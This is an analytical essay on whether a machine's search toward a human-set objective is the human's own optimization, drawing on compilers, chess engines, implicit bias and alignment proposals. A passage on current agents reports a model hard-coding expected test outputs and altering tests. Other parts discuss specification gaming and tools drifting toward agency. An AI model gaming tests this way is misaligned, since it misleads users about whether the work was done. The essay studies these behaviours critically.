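# Whether Search Toward a Human-Specified Objective Counts as the Human's Own Optimization

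## What the question asks and the two answers to it

People often give computers a goal and leave the procedure to the machine. A dispatcher gives a route planner a list of deliveries and asks for the lowest-cost route. A programmer gives an AI system a set of tests and asks for code that passes them. The machine searches through possibilities and returns one, and people who think about AI disagree over how far that result is the work of the person who asked. One answer is that the person supplied the direction and the machine only carried out the search. The other is that the search settled many details the person never considered, and it is odd to call those choices the person's own.

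An *objective* is what the person asks for, stated as a goal, a score to maximize or a set of conditions to meet. TeachBooks' *Formal definition* gives the textbook version, in which a function $f$ assigns a real number to each option in an allowed set $A$, and the task is to find an element $x_0$ of $A$ such that $f(x_0) \leq f(x)$ for every $x$ in $A$ (or $\geq$, if more is better). This definition allows ties, so more than one element may qualify. A *satisfying solution* is any candidate that meets the objective as stated, and there may be one or billions.

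*Search* is a process that considers candidate solutions and returns one that does well by the objective. Researchers disagree about which processes qualify. Ivan Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, reserves the word for processes that evaluate a number of candidates before returning the best, which excludes thermostats. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, uses it for anything that takes in a goal from a broad class and returns a plan that scores well on it, however it produces the plan. His example, in *What’s General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), is somebody planning a trip to the grocery store. They find a gap in a tight calendar, pick a store close to where they will be at that time, and leave details like the exact route for later, all without comparing whole trips.

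The grocery trip also includes some *unspecified choices*, which are features of the result that were determined by the search rather than the objective. For example, the goal was to get groceries, but the choice of store came from a rule of thumb about saving time.

The remaining term, *optimization*, means steering toward outcomes that rank high by some objective and would be unlikely by chance. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) suggests quantifying it by counting the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved and dividing by the number of all possible outcomes. A smaller fraction means more optimization.

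Suppose a depot manager asks a scheduling system for the cheapest delivery schedule. Of the 30,000 schedules that comply with the rules on working hours, three tie for cheapest. They differ only in whether the night route goes to Ana, Bashir or Carol, who all cost the same. The system returns the schedule with Bashir on nights.

By Yudkowsky's measure, the system hit a target of 3 in 30,000, and the figure would have been the same if it had chosen Ana or Carol. So the manager's objective accounts for all of the optimization that the measure captures, but it doesn't explain why the system chose Bashir over the other two. Perhaps it was because of the order in which the software read the staff list. Whatever makes a search return one satisfying solution rather than another is called *inductive bias*. It need not be a preference, though it can be. If the vendor had quietly added a rule that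 breaks ties in favour of drivers who rarely complain, the search would have a second objective that the manager didn't write.

Alex Flint's definition of an optimizing system in *The ground of optimization* (2020) allows this looseness. Such a system tends toward a small set of target configurations from many starting points, and keeps doing so after something disturbs it. The set can have several members, and a disturbance may change which one the system reaches. A growing tree that loses some branches will still grow to full size, but in a different shape. Similarly, if someone shuffles the staff list, the depot may still get its minimum cost, but with Carol on nights.

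### The tool view

The first answer, which I'll call the *tool view*, is that the result is the person's own optimization because the direction comes from the objective. Wentworth's picture of search is about the best support this view has, though he does not put it in those words and is not writing about ownership.

The picture comes from "Retarget the Search", an alignment proposal in Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). The proposal assumes that a trained AI system ends up with an internal concept for something worth aiming at, such as what the user intends, and that it develops an internal, general-purpose search process that works on whatever goal it receives. If both assumptions hold, researchers would find the concept and the search process, then rewire the search process to take the concept as its goal.

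If the same search process could be given a different goal, then its capability is separable from its direction. The machinery that plans a delivery round could plan a wedding, just as a path-finding algorithm accepts any start and end point on a map. Wentworth argues that even the shortcuts that make search fast depend mostly on the environment and only slightly on the goal. For example, someone short of time does well to find a free slot first, whether they are planning a meeting or a holiday. On this account, a search process has no goal of its own, and its direction comes entirely from whoever supplies the goal.

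Does it matter that people state their goals imprecisely? Wentworth's answer, in *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), is that imprecision alone does little harm. Let $u$ be what the person really values and $f$ the objective as stated, and suppose the two never differ by more than $\varepsilon$ on any option. If $x$ is the option that maximizes $f$ and $y$ the one that maximizes $u$, then

$$u(x) \;\geq\; f(x) - \varepsilon \;\geq\; f(y) - \varepsilon \;\geq\; u(y) - 2\varepsilon.$$

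The search returns something within $2\varepsilon$ of the best the person could have had. This guarantee fails when $f$ is badly wrong somewhere, because a strong search will go there. Wentworth gives the example of a Soviet nail factory. Planners rewarded it for the number of nails and got heaps of useless thumbtacks, then rewarded it for weight and got big useless lumps of metal.

This argument is good on how much value the person gets but weaker on whose choices they are. If the depot manager truly does not care who drives at night, then $f$ equals $u$, $\varepsilon$ is zero, and the guarantee holds perfectly whichever of the three drivers is chosen. But it gives no reason to choose Bashir over the other two. A defender of the tool view can reply that a choice nobody cares about is not worth owning, which seems right as long as Bashir does not care either.

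Researchers also disagree about whether trained systems would contain a search process that can be given a new goal. In the discussion under Wentworth's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that no system can consider anything like $10^{100}$ plans. It might consider ten, or a million, and pick the best, but then most of the narrowing down happens in whatever produced those candidates, and giving the final comparison a new goal may not change that part. Wentworth answered that there are general methods for producing shortcuts, such as dropping most of a problem's constraints and solving what remains. A maze-solver does this when it ignores the walls and heads straight for the exit. Shah came to accept that a trained system could plausibly have the structure Wentworth described, but he still expected real systems to rely more on habits fitted to their training and less on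 search. Vendrov goes further and doubts that training favours internal search at all, because search takes computation that the system could use for a better set of habits.

This matters for the tool view because, when habits fitted to old goals generate the candidates, the person's objective only determines which candidate is selected.

Wentworth says that the proposal leaves open how to pick the right target, and that aiming a superintelligence at a slightly wrong one would be fatal. *The pointer resolution problem* (2024) adds that the AI might have a concept of what people care about, but one so fuzzy that pointing at it would leave much to fill in. The proposal was still part of Wentworth's plan at the end of 2025, according to *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025).

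### The gap-filling view

The second answer, the *gap-filling view*, is that choices the search makes are not the person's own if the person did not specify them. Its best-known illustration is a thought experiment in Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007).

Yudkowsky imagines a mindless device called an Outcome Pump. It contains a small time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs, so the user only experiences a history in which that outcome occurred. The user can also set a different chance of a reset for each outcome. If heads brings a 99% chance of a reset and tails a 1% chance, the user will see a fair coin come up tails 99 times in 100.

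Your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you use a wheelchair and cannot go in. The Pump can't take instructions in English, so you show it a photograph of her head and shoulders, have it identify the rest of her body, and set it to make a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. Then the gas main explodes, killing her and throwing her body high into the air and away from the building. The Pump has an Emergency Regret Button, and any history in which you press it is almost certain to reset. But in this history you never press it, because a burning beam falls on you as you reach out.

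Suppose you had forbidden explosions. She might then fall from a second-story window and break her neck, which also puts her outside the building. You could forbid that too and go on to the next case, but Yudkowsky argues that you would never finish, because you would have to judge every possible course of events one at a time. "You failed to ask for what you really wanted," he writes. You wanted her alive, unhurt and not terrified, and you would rather the family dog survived as well, though you would give up the dog to save her. None of this was in the distance function. He concludes that no wish is safe unless it contains all of a person's morality.

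He argues that people miss the gaps because they only think of solutions they would use themselves. He cites some early biologists who held that selection for small populations would lead animals to restrain their breeding. When experimenters imposed that selection in the laboratory, the animals became cannibals, eating immature females in particular. This met the objective, but the biologists had not thought of it.

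One weakness of the case is that the explosion depends on the Pump's settings. The Pump reweights what might have happened anyway, and firefighters rescue people far more often than gas explosions throw them clear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a rescue is 1 in 10 and the chance of the explosion is 1 in a million, and that the Pump resets 99% of the time after a rescue but only 90% of the time after the explosion, which carries her further. The rescue is still ten thousand times more likely to be the final outcome. To get the explosion, the user has to reward distance very steeply. The result therefore depends on both the objective and the world's ordinary odds, and with a gentle objective it depends mostly on the odds. This makes the Pump look less dangerous, but it doesn't show that the user made the choices, because the ordinary odds now determine what the user left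 unspecified.

In 2024 Yudkowsky added a note rejecting the reading that the essay claims AI systems would be unable to understand what humans want. The example contains no AI and is about how much information it takes to describe human values. A current AI model would recognize at once that the mother should survive, and it would fill the gaps in the wish sensibly, but the model would be filling them rather than the person. The same is true of Yudkowsky's own remedy. He says that the only safe genie is one that shares all your standards of judgment, and that with such a genie you need not wish for anything. The genie's copy of your values then determines the outcome instead of your wish.

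### Why AI safety researchers care

Some proposals for making AI safer depend on which answer is right. In *Cyborgism*, Nicholas Kees and janus (2023) argue for augmenting human safety researchers rather than building autonomous AI agents to do the research. They would use language models that have had only basic training on text. Such a model continues a document plausibly and pursues no goal of its own, so a person would supply the goals. Their main example is Loom, a program that shows many continuations of a text as a tree. The user prunes some branches, follows others, and asks for more wherever the text looks promising.

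This is supposed to be safe because "the human is the only one steering". *The Compleat Cybornaut*, an introduction to the same programme, likewise describes it as using the models' intelligence while people keep control. Other authors want to pair people with algorithms to improve performance. *Effective Generative AI* (2024) calls such pairs centaurs and discusses when a purely artificial system should take the lead instead. An older argument about "tool AI", meaning systems that calculate or advise and leave the acting to people, also depends on where the direction comes from.

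If the tool view is right, a person can keep adding search power without handing over any control. Kees and janus doubt this. They give the example of designing a missile. Better shaping and finer aiming make it more accurate up to a point, but nobody can predict the wind exactly, so the designer installs a computer that steers toward whatever target the user specifies. This makes the missile much more useful, but it also moves a little of the steering into the missile. Kees and janus expect most ways of making AI useful to have the same effect. They list as a significant risk that people, lacking a precise account of agency, will build systems in which the human is "not the source of agency" without noticing.

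Loom has a milder form of this difficulty. The model writes the branches and the user picks among them, so Shah's point about candidates also applies. A person who chooses among five continuations is steering, but only among those five unless she writes a sixth herself.

### Three questions inside "the human's own"

Much of the argument arises because calling a result "the human's own" can mean that the objective determined it, that the person intended it, or that the person should get the credit or blame for it. A single result can fit some of these meanings and not others.

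The depot and the Outcome Pump differ on the first two. The manager's objective did not determine that Bashir would drive at night, and she may be content that he does. The Pump's objective, with a steep enough reward for distance, did determine the explosion, since an explosion carries a body further than a firefighter does, and the user was horrified. The explosion, unlike Bashir's night shift, is a case of *specification gaming*, which means meeting the stated objective in a way its author did not want. Anyone who argues from one case to the other without acknowledging the shift will conclude more than the argument supports.

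Whether the objective determined the result is mostly a question for mathematics and experiment. Researchers can count the solutions that satisfy the objective, or measure how much those solutions differ. They can also rerun the search from a different starting point, or give several AI systems the same incomplete instruction, and see which features of the result change. Chess games in which a human plays with an engine's help are relevant to a related question, which is how much the human still directs the play once the engine is far stronger.

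What the person meant is harder to observe. Philosophers have long argued over the difference between intending a result and merely foreseeing it, and some hold that a tool can become part of its user's mind, which would make the tool's choices the user's own in a fairly literal sense. Evidence of what the person meant also includes *endorsement*, her acceptance of some feature of the result. The depot manager might have said beforehand that any of the three drivers would do, or she might have approved the finished schedule after looking at it. Both would be endorsement, but only the first would show that she left the choice of driver open on purpose. If she did neither, we can only consider what she would have said.

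The evidence on credit and blame comes from experiments on how people judge those who delegate, and from a great deal of law. Courts have had to decide when a principal, the person on whose behalf a delegate acts, must answer for the delegate's choices, and whether someone who typed a prompt is the author of the resulting picture. These rulings are poor evidence on the other two questions. An employer can be liable for an employee's act that it neither specified nor wanted, because somebody has to pay the injured party and the employer is well placed to do it. If Bashir falls asleep at the wheel, a court could hold the depot responsible without asking why the software picked him.

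## Arguments from calculators, compilers and chess engines

People often defend the tool view by pointing to machines that nobody credits with choices of their own. Written out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. When someone uses a calculator, a compiler or a chess engine, the result is that person's own optimization, however much of the work the machine did.
2. An AI system that searches for something to meet a person's objective is like these machines in the way that matters, because the person supplies the goal and the machine only supplies work.
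3. So the result of the AI system's search is the person's own optimization too.

The argument dates back to at least 1960. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that designers and operators of automated machines do not really understand many of the steps by which the machines reach their conclusions, so they may not foresee harm in time to stop it. Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist who had written a program that learned to play checkers, disagreed. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules that the programmer also wrote.

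Samuel traces the result to the programmer, who is usually not the user. Someone who buys a chess engine has written none of its rules. Even if Samuel is right, the engine's moves may be due more to its programmers than to the buyer, and the tool view is a claim about the buyer. It therefore helps to ask what the user of each device determines.

### Calculators

A person who types 347 × 29 into a calculator has fully determined the result, since only 10,063 is correct and every working calculator returns it. The calculator doesn't compare candidates, so this barely counts as search. The person probably didn't know the answer beforehand, which shows that a result can be new to someone even when their question already determined it.

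One small exception is that some calculators give 9 for 6÷2(1+2) and others give 1, because manufacturers disagree about whether multiplication written without a sign comes before division. The user can remove the ambiguity by adding another pair of brackets.

Premise 1 is therefore true of calculators, but only because their answers leave nothing for anyone else to choose. That reason does not apply to a machine that can select from several acceptable answers.

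### Compilers and the as-if rule

A compiler translates source code, the text a programmer writes, into instructions for a processor. The C++ programming language has a precise rule about how much of the result the programmer's text fixes. *General principles*, a chapter of the draft standard for the language, describes an imaginary computer that runs the program as written, and requires real compilers to reproduce only the program's *observable behaviour*. This has three parts:

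- When the program ends, its files must hold something that the imaginary computer could have written.
- A prompt must reach the user before the program waits for a reply.
- The program must perform every access to data marked `volatile`, a keyword that tells the compiler that each read and write counts.

A compiler can reorder, merge or drop steps in the source code, provided that the program's observable behaviour is the same as if the compiler had followed the code exactly. Programmers call this the "as-if" rule. Infinitely many machine programs satisfy it, if only because one can always add an instruction that does nothing.

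Even the observable behaviour is not always fixed. Suppose a line of code passes two values to a function, and computing the first prints "left" while computing the second prints "right". The C++ standard does not specify which value is computed first, so a compliant compiler may produce a program that prints the words in either order. Some operations have undefined behaviour, which means the standard places no requirements on what happens if a program performs them.

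Programmers mostly don't care about these details, such as which part of the processor holds a number. D'Silva, Payer and Song, in *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization* (2015), collected cases where they do care. In one, a function reads a user's password into memory, computes a hash from it (a scrambled code that can stand in for the password), overwrites the password with zeros and returns the hash. The programmer included the overwriting step so that an attacker who later gets access to the program's memory won't find the password.

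But no later line reads those zeros, so the step is a "dead store", a write whose value the program never uses. The compiler may remove it because doing so saves time and leaves the observable behaviour unchanged. If it does, the password stays in memory. GCC, a widely used compiler, removes dead stores by default when optimization is on.

A compiler that removes dead stores is working correctly, and researchers have formally proved that the removal preserves what a program computes. D'Silva and colleagues explain the problem by defining equivalence relative to an observer. Two programs are equivalent if everything the observer could see in a run of either one could also appear in a run of the other. For example, one program sets $x=5$ and $y=x+1$, and another sets $x=3$ and $y=x+3$. Both end with $y=6$. An observer who sees only the final $y$ can't tell them apart, but one who also sees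 $x$ can. The proofs about compilers assume an observer who sees the program's results, while the programmer was worried about an attacker who sees its memory.

Compilers can cause similar trouble with timing. Programmers writing encryption code sometimes make both branches of a decision do the same amount of arithmetic, so that an attacker who times the program learns nothing about the secret key. A compiler may simplify one branch and bring back the difference in timing.

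The password case is an odd example of an unspecified choice, because the programmer did write down what she wanted. But an ordinary assignment only lets her write "put zeros here", and the as-if rule lets the compiler ignore that instruction when nothing depends on the zeros. Workarounds include a Microsoft function for wiping memory and, in some cases, `volatile`, though D'Silva and colleagues note that programmers misuse `volatile` and that even compilers mishandle it. Turning off all optimization is another option, but it can make a program about five times slower.

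A defender of the tool view could say that the programmer chose a language with this rule and asked for optimized code, so she accepted whatever the rule permits. Similarly, according to Xu, Lu and colleagues in *Silent Bugs Matter* (2023), compiler developers expect users to follow the specification strictly and understand all its assumptions, while users may wrongly believe that their code is secure. That may be a sensible way to decide who should fix the bug, but it's a poor reason to think that the programmer directed the outcome. Accepting a language's rules in general doesn't mean endorsing everything they allow, and she wrote a line specifically to prevent this outcome.

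### Superoptimizers

Ordinary compilers improve code mostly by applying known transformations, while a superoptimizer searches for the best possible version. *Superoptimizer* (Massalin, 1987) describes a program that takes a short piece of machine code and finds the shortest code that computes the same function. Using a table of processor instructions, the program generates every sequence of length one, then length two, and so on, until it finds a match.

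The main example is the signum function, which returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. An ordinary C compiler produced nine instructions for it. Massalin says that most programmers would need eight and that clever ones can manage with six. The superoptimizer found four, with no comparisons or jumps:

1. Add $x$ to itself. This moves the bit that records the sign of $x$ into the carry flag, a one-bit store in the processor.
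2. Take a second storage location and subtract from it both its own contents and the carry. Whatever it held before, it now holds −1 if $x$ was negative and 0 otherwise.
3. Negate the doubled $x$. The carry flag is now 1 unless $x$ was zero.
4. Double the second location and add the carry. The result is $-2+1=-1$ for negative $x$, $0+0=0$ for zero and $0+1=1$ for positive $x$.

Massalin calls the program's logic convoluted, and someone asking for a short signum function is unlikely to have had it in mind. But the objective explains the program's most striking feature, its length, because four instructions is the minimum on that processor. If several four-instruction programs work, the order of the instruction table determines which one the user gets. This is an inductive bias, much like the staff list that may have put Bashir on nights.

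The user can also steer the search by changing the table of instructions it draws from. When Massalin left out conditional jumps, the search produced a five-instruction routine for absolute value that was longer than the usual method but possibly faster on processors where jumps are slow.

Proving that two programs compute the same function was very slow, so Massalin had the superoptimizer run each candidate on chosen inputs instead, which let it test 50,000 programs a second. For signum, the inputs were −1000, 0 and 456, followed by every whole number from −1024 to 1024. In effect, the superoptimizer searched for programs that gave the right answers on these inputs, rather than programs proven to compute the same function, and Massalin inspected the survivors by hand.

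A program could pass such a test by storing the two thousand expected answers and looking them up. The search never reached such a program, because the superoptimizer tries short programs first and this one would be much longer than four instructions. The bias toward short programs did more than the test to rule out this kind of specification gaming.

### How a chess engine chooses a move

Chess supports the tool view less clearly than it seems to, because its goal can leave several moves equally good. The rules determine which moves are legal, checkmate is the goal, and the user supplies the position. But with perfect play from both sides, every position is a win, a draw or a loss, and all moves that preserve the best available result satisfy the goal equally well. White, for example, has twenty possible first moves. If the starting position is a draw, which most experts believe but nobody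 has proved, then every first move that keeps the draw is equally good.

No engine can calculate from the first move to the end of the game. It looks some number of moves ahead and then estimates who is better with an *evaluation function* $e$, usually in units of a pawn. In the classic design, the value of a position $s$ for the player to move, looking $d$ moves ahead, is

$$V_0(s)=e(s), \qquad V_d(s)=\max_{m}\,\bigl[-V_{d-1}(s_m)\bigr],$$

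where $s_m$ is the position after move $m$. The minus sign appears because whatever is good for one player is bad for the other.

Suppose White has two moves and the engine searches as far as Black's reply. Black's replies to the first move leave White ahead by 0.3 or 2 pawns, and the replies to the second leave White ahead by 0.2 or 5. The engine scores each move by Black's best reply, so the moves score 0.3 and 0.2, and it chooses the first. Real engines save time by skipping branches that cannot change the answer, and they search deeper in lines that seem critical.

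If both moves actually lead to a draw, the user's goal doesn't distinguish between them, and the engine picks the move scored 0.3 over the one scored 0.2 only because of $e$. The engine's builders either wrote that function, with points for things like material and king safety, or trained a neural network to supply it. Two engines with different evaluation functions can therefore return different moves from the same position, even when the goal and the rules are the same. When two moves have the same score, a typical engine keeps the one it examined first. An engine running on several processor cores may give different moves on different runs, because the cores don't always finish in the same order.

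When a chess engine gives two moves the same score, the choice between them probably doesn't matter to a user who only wants to know whether she is winning. It does matter if she has to play the rest of the game herself, because one move may lead to a quiet endgame and the other to a wild attack, even when both score 0.3. She asked for the best move, but the engine's choice also affects the style of play she has to continue.

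### The tool AI debate

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps as an example to argue for a safer way of building advanced AI. In a review of the Singularity Institute, the AI research organization where Yudkowsky worked, he wrote that he thought it had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent (Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*). As he understood it, Google Maps scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The user can take the route, ignore it or change the settings. He also counted Rybka, a leading chess engine of the time, as a tool.

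Karnofsky describes an agent and a tool as two sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action would maximize some quantity $P$, given the data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool reports the calculation, including the likely consequences and other actions that would score well. He argues that most software keeps these steps separate, so programmers can leave out the part that acts, and that such a tool would have no reason to deceive anyone.

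This is mainly an argument about safety. The search happens in the first step, which both designs share, so it settles any choice that $P$ left open before the designs differ. For example, a shortcut past a primary school is the same unspecified choice whether the route is shown to a driver or followed by a self-driving car.

However, the second step does affect endorsement. A driver who sees three routes and picks the one along the river has chosen to go that way, unlike a passenger who falls asleep in a self-driving car.

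Yudkowsky replied later that year, and part of his reply is directly about what the search settles. A route planner doesn't check every route. He said that if he were designing one he would start with A\*, a standard method that ranks partial routes by their cost so far plus an estimate of the cost remaining. If that was too slow, he would try weighted A\*, which multiplies the estimate by some factor $w$ greater than 1. Provided that the original estimate is never too high, the cost $C$ of the route it returns satisfies

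$$C \leq w\,C^{*},$$

where $C^{*}$ is the cost of the best route. With $w=1.2$ and a best route of 50 minutes, the planner might return anything up to 60 minutes, and the details of the algorithm determine which route that is. On harder problems, Yudkowsky expects the answer to depend on the goal together with whatever kinds of answer the system finds easy to invent. If so, premise 2 is in trouble, because the machine is supplying more than work.

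He also doubted the report would help much. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could recommend a pawn move, but the recommendation was based on a tree of billions of move sequences. A user who approves the move has not approved features of it she cannot see.

Asking for reports that people can understand raises a further problem if the system selects its reports by their effect on the reader. Yudkowsky borrows an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system tells him he will certainly die soon. He despairs and ends his life, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

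Karnofsky can answer that the example doesn't apply to his design, because his tool isn't instructed to maximize anything about the reader. But the example still bears on endorsement. If the search also chose the words that won the user's approval, that approval is weaker evidence that the choice was hers.

Yudkowsky also argued that a lot of software already acts without human approval. Cars adjust their own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders faster than anyone could approve them. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen goes much further, arguing that there will always be demand for a system that does the driving, because someone using Google Maps wants to be at their destination, not to have good directions. Human review is also slow. If a person accounts for half the time a trading system takes to make a decision, even infinitely fast software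 can only double its speed, so the firm has a reason to remove the person.

Gwern adds that agents will be better thinkers, because a system that can choose which data to examine and how long to compute will learn more efficiently than one that can't. The short post *Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan a tool can find may be to put the tool in charge, since it may be its user's most capable resource.

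RAND, a policy research institute, modelled one world that limits AI to assisting people and another that embraces AI agents. It estimated that the second world's economy would grow 3.8 percentage points faster per year on average between 2025 and 2045. Both scenarios are deliberate extremes, and the agent scenario assumes that people have solved the safety problems. The estimate supports Gwern's claim about incentives but does not show that firms will act on those incentives.

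Incentives affect how often anyone will look at the choices a search makes, but they don't determine whose choices those are. Gwern expects people to check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it.

One of his examples, drivers who follow the same navigation software, does bear on ownership. Each driver asks for the fastest route, but their combined choices change the traffic and can slow the roads for everyone. In the extreme case, known as Braess's paradox, opening an extra road makes every journey longer. No driver asked for that, even if the software gave each of them exactly what they requested.

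### What current AI agents share with these devices

The analogies are persuasive because the devices seem to have one right answer, a narrow domain and predictable output. Only the calculator really has one right answer. Predictability also matters less than it seems to. Hardly anyone could have predicted the four instructions that Massalin's superoptimizer found, but that alone is no reason to deny that they were what the user asked for.

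The narrow domain matters more. A chess engine can only return a legal move, so someone who uses it knows roughly what sort of thing it will determine and can decide in advance that she doesn't mind, which is a form of endorsement. This went wrong with the deleted password wipe, because the programmer did not realize that the compiler could determine what remained in memory.

AI agents carry out tasks over many steps with tools like a web browser or a code editor, and their domain is usually much wider than that of a calculator, compiler or chess engine. Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book a trip to Lisbon in May for under €1,200. Her request leaves open the airline, the neighbourhood, the refund terms and what the agent tells the hotel about her. She will care about some of these choices and can't list them all beforehand.

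Agents also do things nobody asked for, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues against building superhuman AI. One of its examples is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic documented that when the model was asked to write code that passes certain tests, it occasionally returned the expected values instead of writing a general solution, and sometimes changed the tests.

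Massalin's superoptimizer also judged programs by test results, but it tried short programs first. A language model has no such restriction, and hard-coding the expected answers may be the easiest way to pass. This behaviour is also hard to fit into Samuel's account. Anthropic's engineers set up the training, but they wrote no rule telling the model to fake its results, and they didn't want it to.

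The supplement argues for a position, and its examples come from models that newer ones have replaced, so they don't establish how often current agents behave this way. But they do show that an agent can meet a stated objective in a way its user would reject, and that the cause need not be a line of code somebody wrote.

A compiler has no information about why a programmer zeroed out a password, but a language model reading the same function would very likely recognize the purpose of that line and could keep it or ask about it. As with the mother in the burning building, though, even a model that guesses well is still supplying part of the objective that the programmer left out.

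## What mathematics shows about choices an objective leaves open

With compilers and chess engines, it can be hard to tell which features of a result came from the user's goal and which came from the machine. Small mathematical problems let us separate the two exactly.

### A line of perfect answers

Suppose a technician wants a lens to sit 2 centimetres forward of its mount. The lens rides on two sliders, one on top of the other, so its position is the sum of their settings, $x+y$. Either slider can also move backwards, which gives a negative setting. The technician asks a program to minimize the squared error in the lens's position:

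$$f(x,y)=(x+y-2)^2$$

The objective's lowest possible value is zero, and every pair of settings that adds up to 2 achieves it. These pairs form a straight line, so the objective has infinitely many optimal solutions.

*Gradient descent*, a common method, repeatedly takes a small step in the direction in which the objective falls fastest. Here the slope is the same for both sliders, $2(x+y-2)$, so every step changes $x$ and $y$ by the same amount and their difference stays the same. If the sliders start at $(0,0)$ and each step is a tenth of the slope, they move to $(0.4,0.4)$, then $(0.64,0.64)$, and approach $(1,1)$. If they start at $(3,0)$, the lens is a centimetre too far forward, so both sliders move back half a centimetre, to $(2.5,-0.5)$.

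Another method adjusts one slider at a time. If it starts at $(0,0)$ and adjusts $x$ first, it moves $x$ to 2, which removes all the error, and stops at $(2,0)$.

All three answers fully satisfy the technician's objective. Her request determined the sum of the settings, while the method and the starting point determined the difference between the settings. She may not mind which answer she gets, but she would if one slider tended to stick when fully extended.

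### Implicit bias

*Implicit bias*, one source of inductive bias, is an optimization method's tendency to favour some of the solutions that satisfy an objective over others when the objective does not specify that preference. It matters in machine learning because a model often has more adjustable numbers, or *weights*, than its training examples can determine.

The lens is a small case of a general result. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) studies models whose output is a weighted sum of their inputs, trained on fewer examples than they have weights. If gradient descent reaches a perfect fit, it reaches the one closest to its starting weights. As with the sliders, this is because each training example can push the weights only along one direction, so gradient descent never moves them in a direction perpendicular to all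 of these. Its step size doesn't affect which perfect fit it reaches.

Other methods use a different measure of closeness. Suppose a model has two weights and must satisfy $w_1+2w_2=1$ to fit its one training example. Starting from $(1,1)$, gradient descent reaches $(0.6,0.2)$. A form of *mirror descent* that multiplies the weights at each step, rather than adding to them, reaches $(0.5,0.25)$. Both solutions fit the example exactly. Gunasekar and colleagues found that, for some methods, even the step size changes the solution.

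Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved a related result about classifiers, programs that sort things into categories. For example, a spam filter might use two numbers, which show how far an email's counts of exclamation marks and links are above or below average. Its training set has one spam email at $(1,2)$ and one genuine email at $(-1,-2)$. The filter multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results, and calls the email spam if the total is positive.

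The usual objective for such a filter, called logistic loss, falls as the training emails move further onto the correct side of the filter's dividing line. Once the filter gets both right, it can lower the loss forever by making its weights larger, so no set of weights is best. But only the ratio of the weights affects which emails it calls spam. Soudry and colleagues showed that under gradient descent this ratio approaches that of the *maximum-margin* classifier, which leaves the widest possible gap between its dividing line and the nearest training example. The objective has no term for this gap. The ratio approaches the one that maximizes it because the loss from each example shrinks exponentially as the weights grow, so the examples nearest the line soon account for almost all of the slope of the loss.

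In the spam example, gradient descent gives links twice the weight of exclamation marks. *Coordinate descent*, which changes whichever single weight has the steepest slope, maximizes a different kind of margin and uses only links. An email at $(3,-1)$ has many exclamation marks but few links. The first filter gives it a positive score, since $3-2=1$, and sends it to the spam folder, while the second gives it a negative score and lets it through.

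The classifier also depends on how long the program runs. The distance to the maximum-margin classifier typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps, while the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. Going from a thousand steps to a million therefore divides the loss by about a thousand but only halves the distance. So a person who stops training when the loss looks small enough is also choosing a classifier, probably without knowing it.

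These proofs concern simple models, and neural networks are harder to analyse. One complication, which *Control Allocation in Neural Network Optimization* (2026) notes in summarising earlier work, is that two networks able to represent exactly the same functions can still have different biases because they arrange their weights differently.

Some evidence suggests that language models behave a little like the sliders. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared two ways of teaching a small language model a new task, which was to do mathematics, answer science questions or use software tools. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce supplied answers, while reinforcement learning lets it produce its own answers and rewards the successful ones. At similar performance on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept their other abilities nearly intact,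 while the fine-tuned ones lost a good deal of theirs.

Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers the model already gives some of the time, so among all the ways to solve the task, it tends to find one close to the original model. They proved this only for a simplified setting. Still, the objective rewarded only success on the new task, and the training method affected whether the model could still do its old ones.

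### Counting the choices left open

It is possible to put a number on how much an objective leaves open. Suppose an engineer asks for a bracket, and designing one involves 40 yes-or-no decisions. There are $2^{40}$ possible designs, about 1.1 trillion. If $2^{25}$ of them, about 34 million, meet her requirements, then the requirements narrow things down to one design in 32,768. *Measuring Optimization Power* converts such fractions into bits, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer:

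$$\log_2\frac{2^{40}}{2^{25}}=15$$

So the objective settles 15 bits and leaves 25 for the search. By the same count, the depot manager's request for the cheapest schedule settled about 13.3 bits and left 1.6 for the choice among three drivers.

The engineer's requirements might rule out only combinations, such as a thin arm with a heavy load, and leave each decision open on its own, so she didn't necessarily settle 15 particular decisions.

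*Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) uses similar quantities to define a percentage: the information that the human's input provides about the output, divided by the total information in the output. If every design was equally likely before anyone knew the engineer's request, and the system chooses at random among the designs that satisfy it, her contribution is 15/40, or 37.5%. If the system instead always returns the same design for the same request, her request fully predicts the output, and her contribution is 100%. It is strange to credit her with the other 25 bits just because the software stopped choosing at random. The formula measures how well the request predicts the result, and part of that predictability comes from the system's own bias.

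A more basic objection is that the count depends on how one divides up the options. Suppose we also count the bracket's serial number, which is ten ones and zeros that the engineer doesn't care about. There are now 50 decisions, of which the objective still settles 15 bits and the search settles 35. Her share has fallen from 37.5% to 30%, although neither her request nor the bracket's shape has changed.

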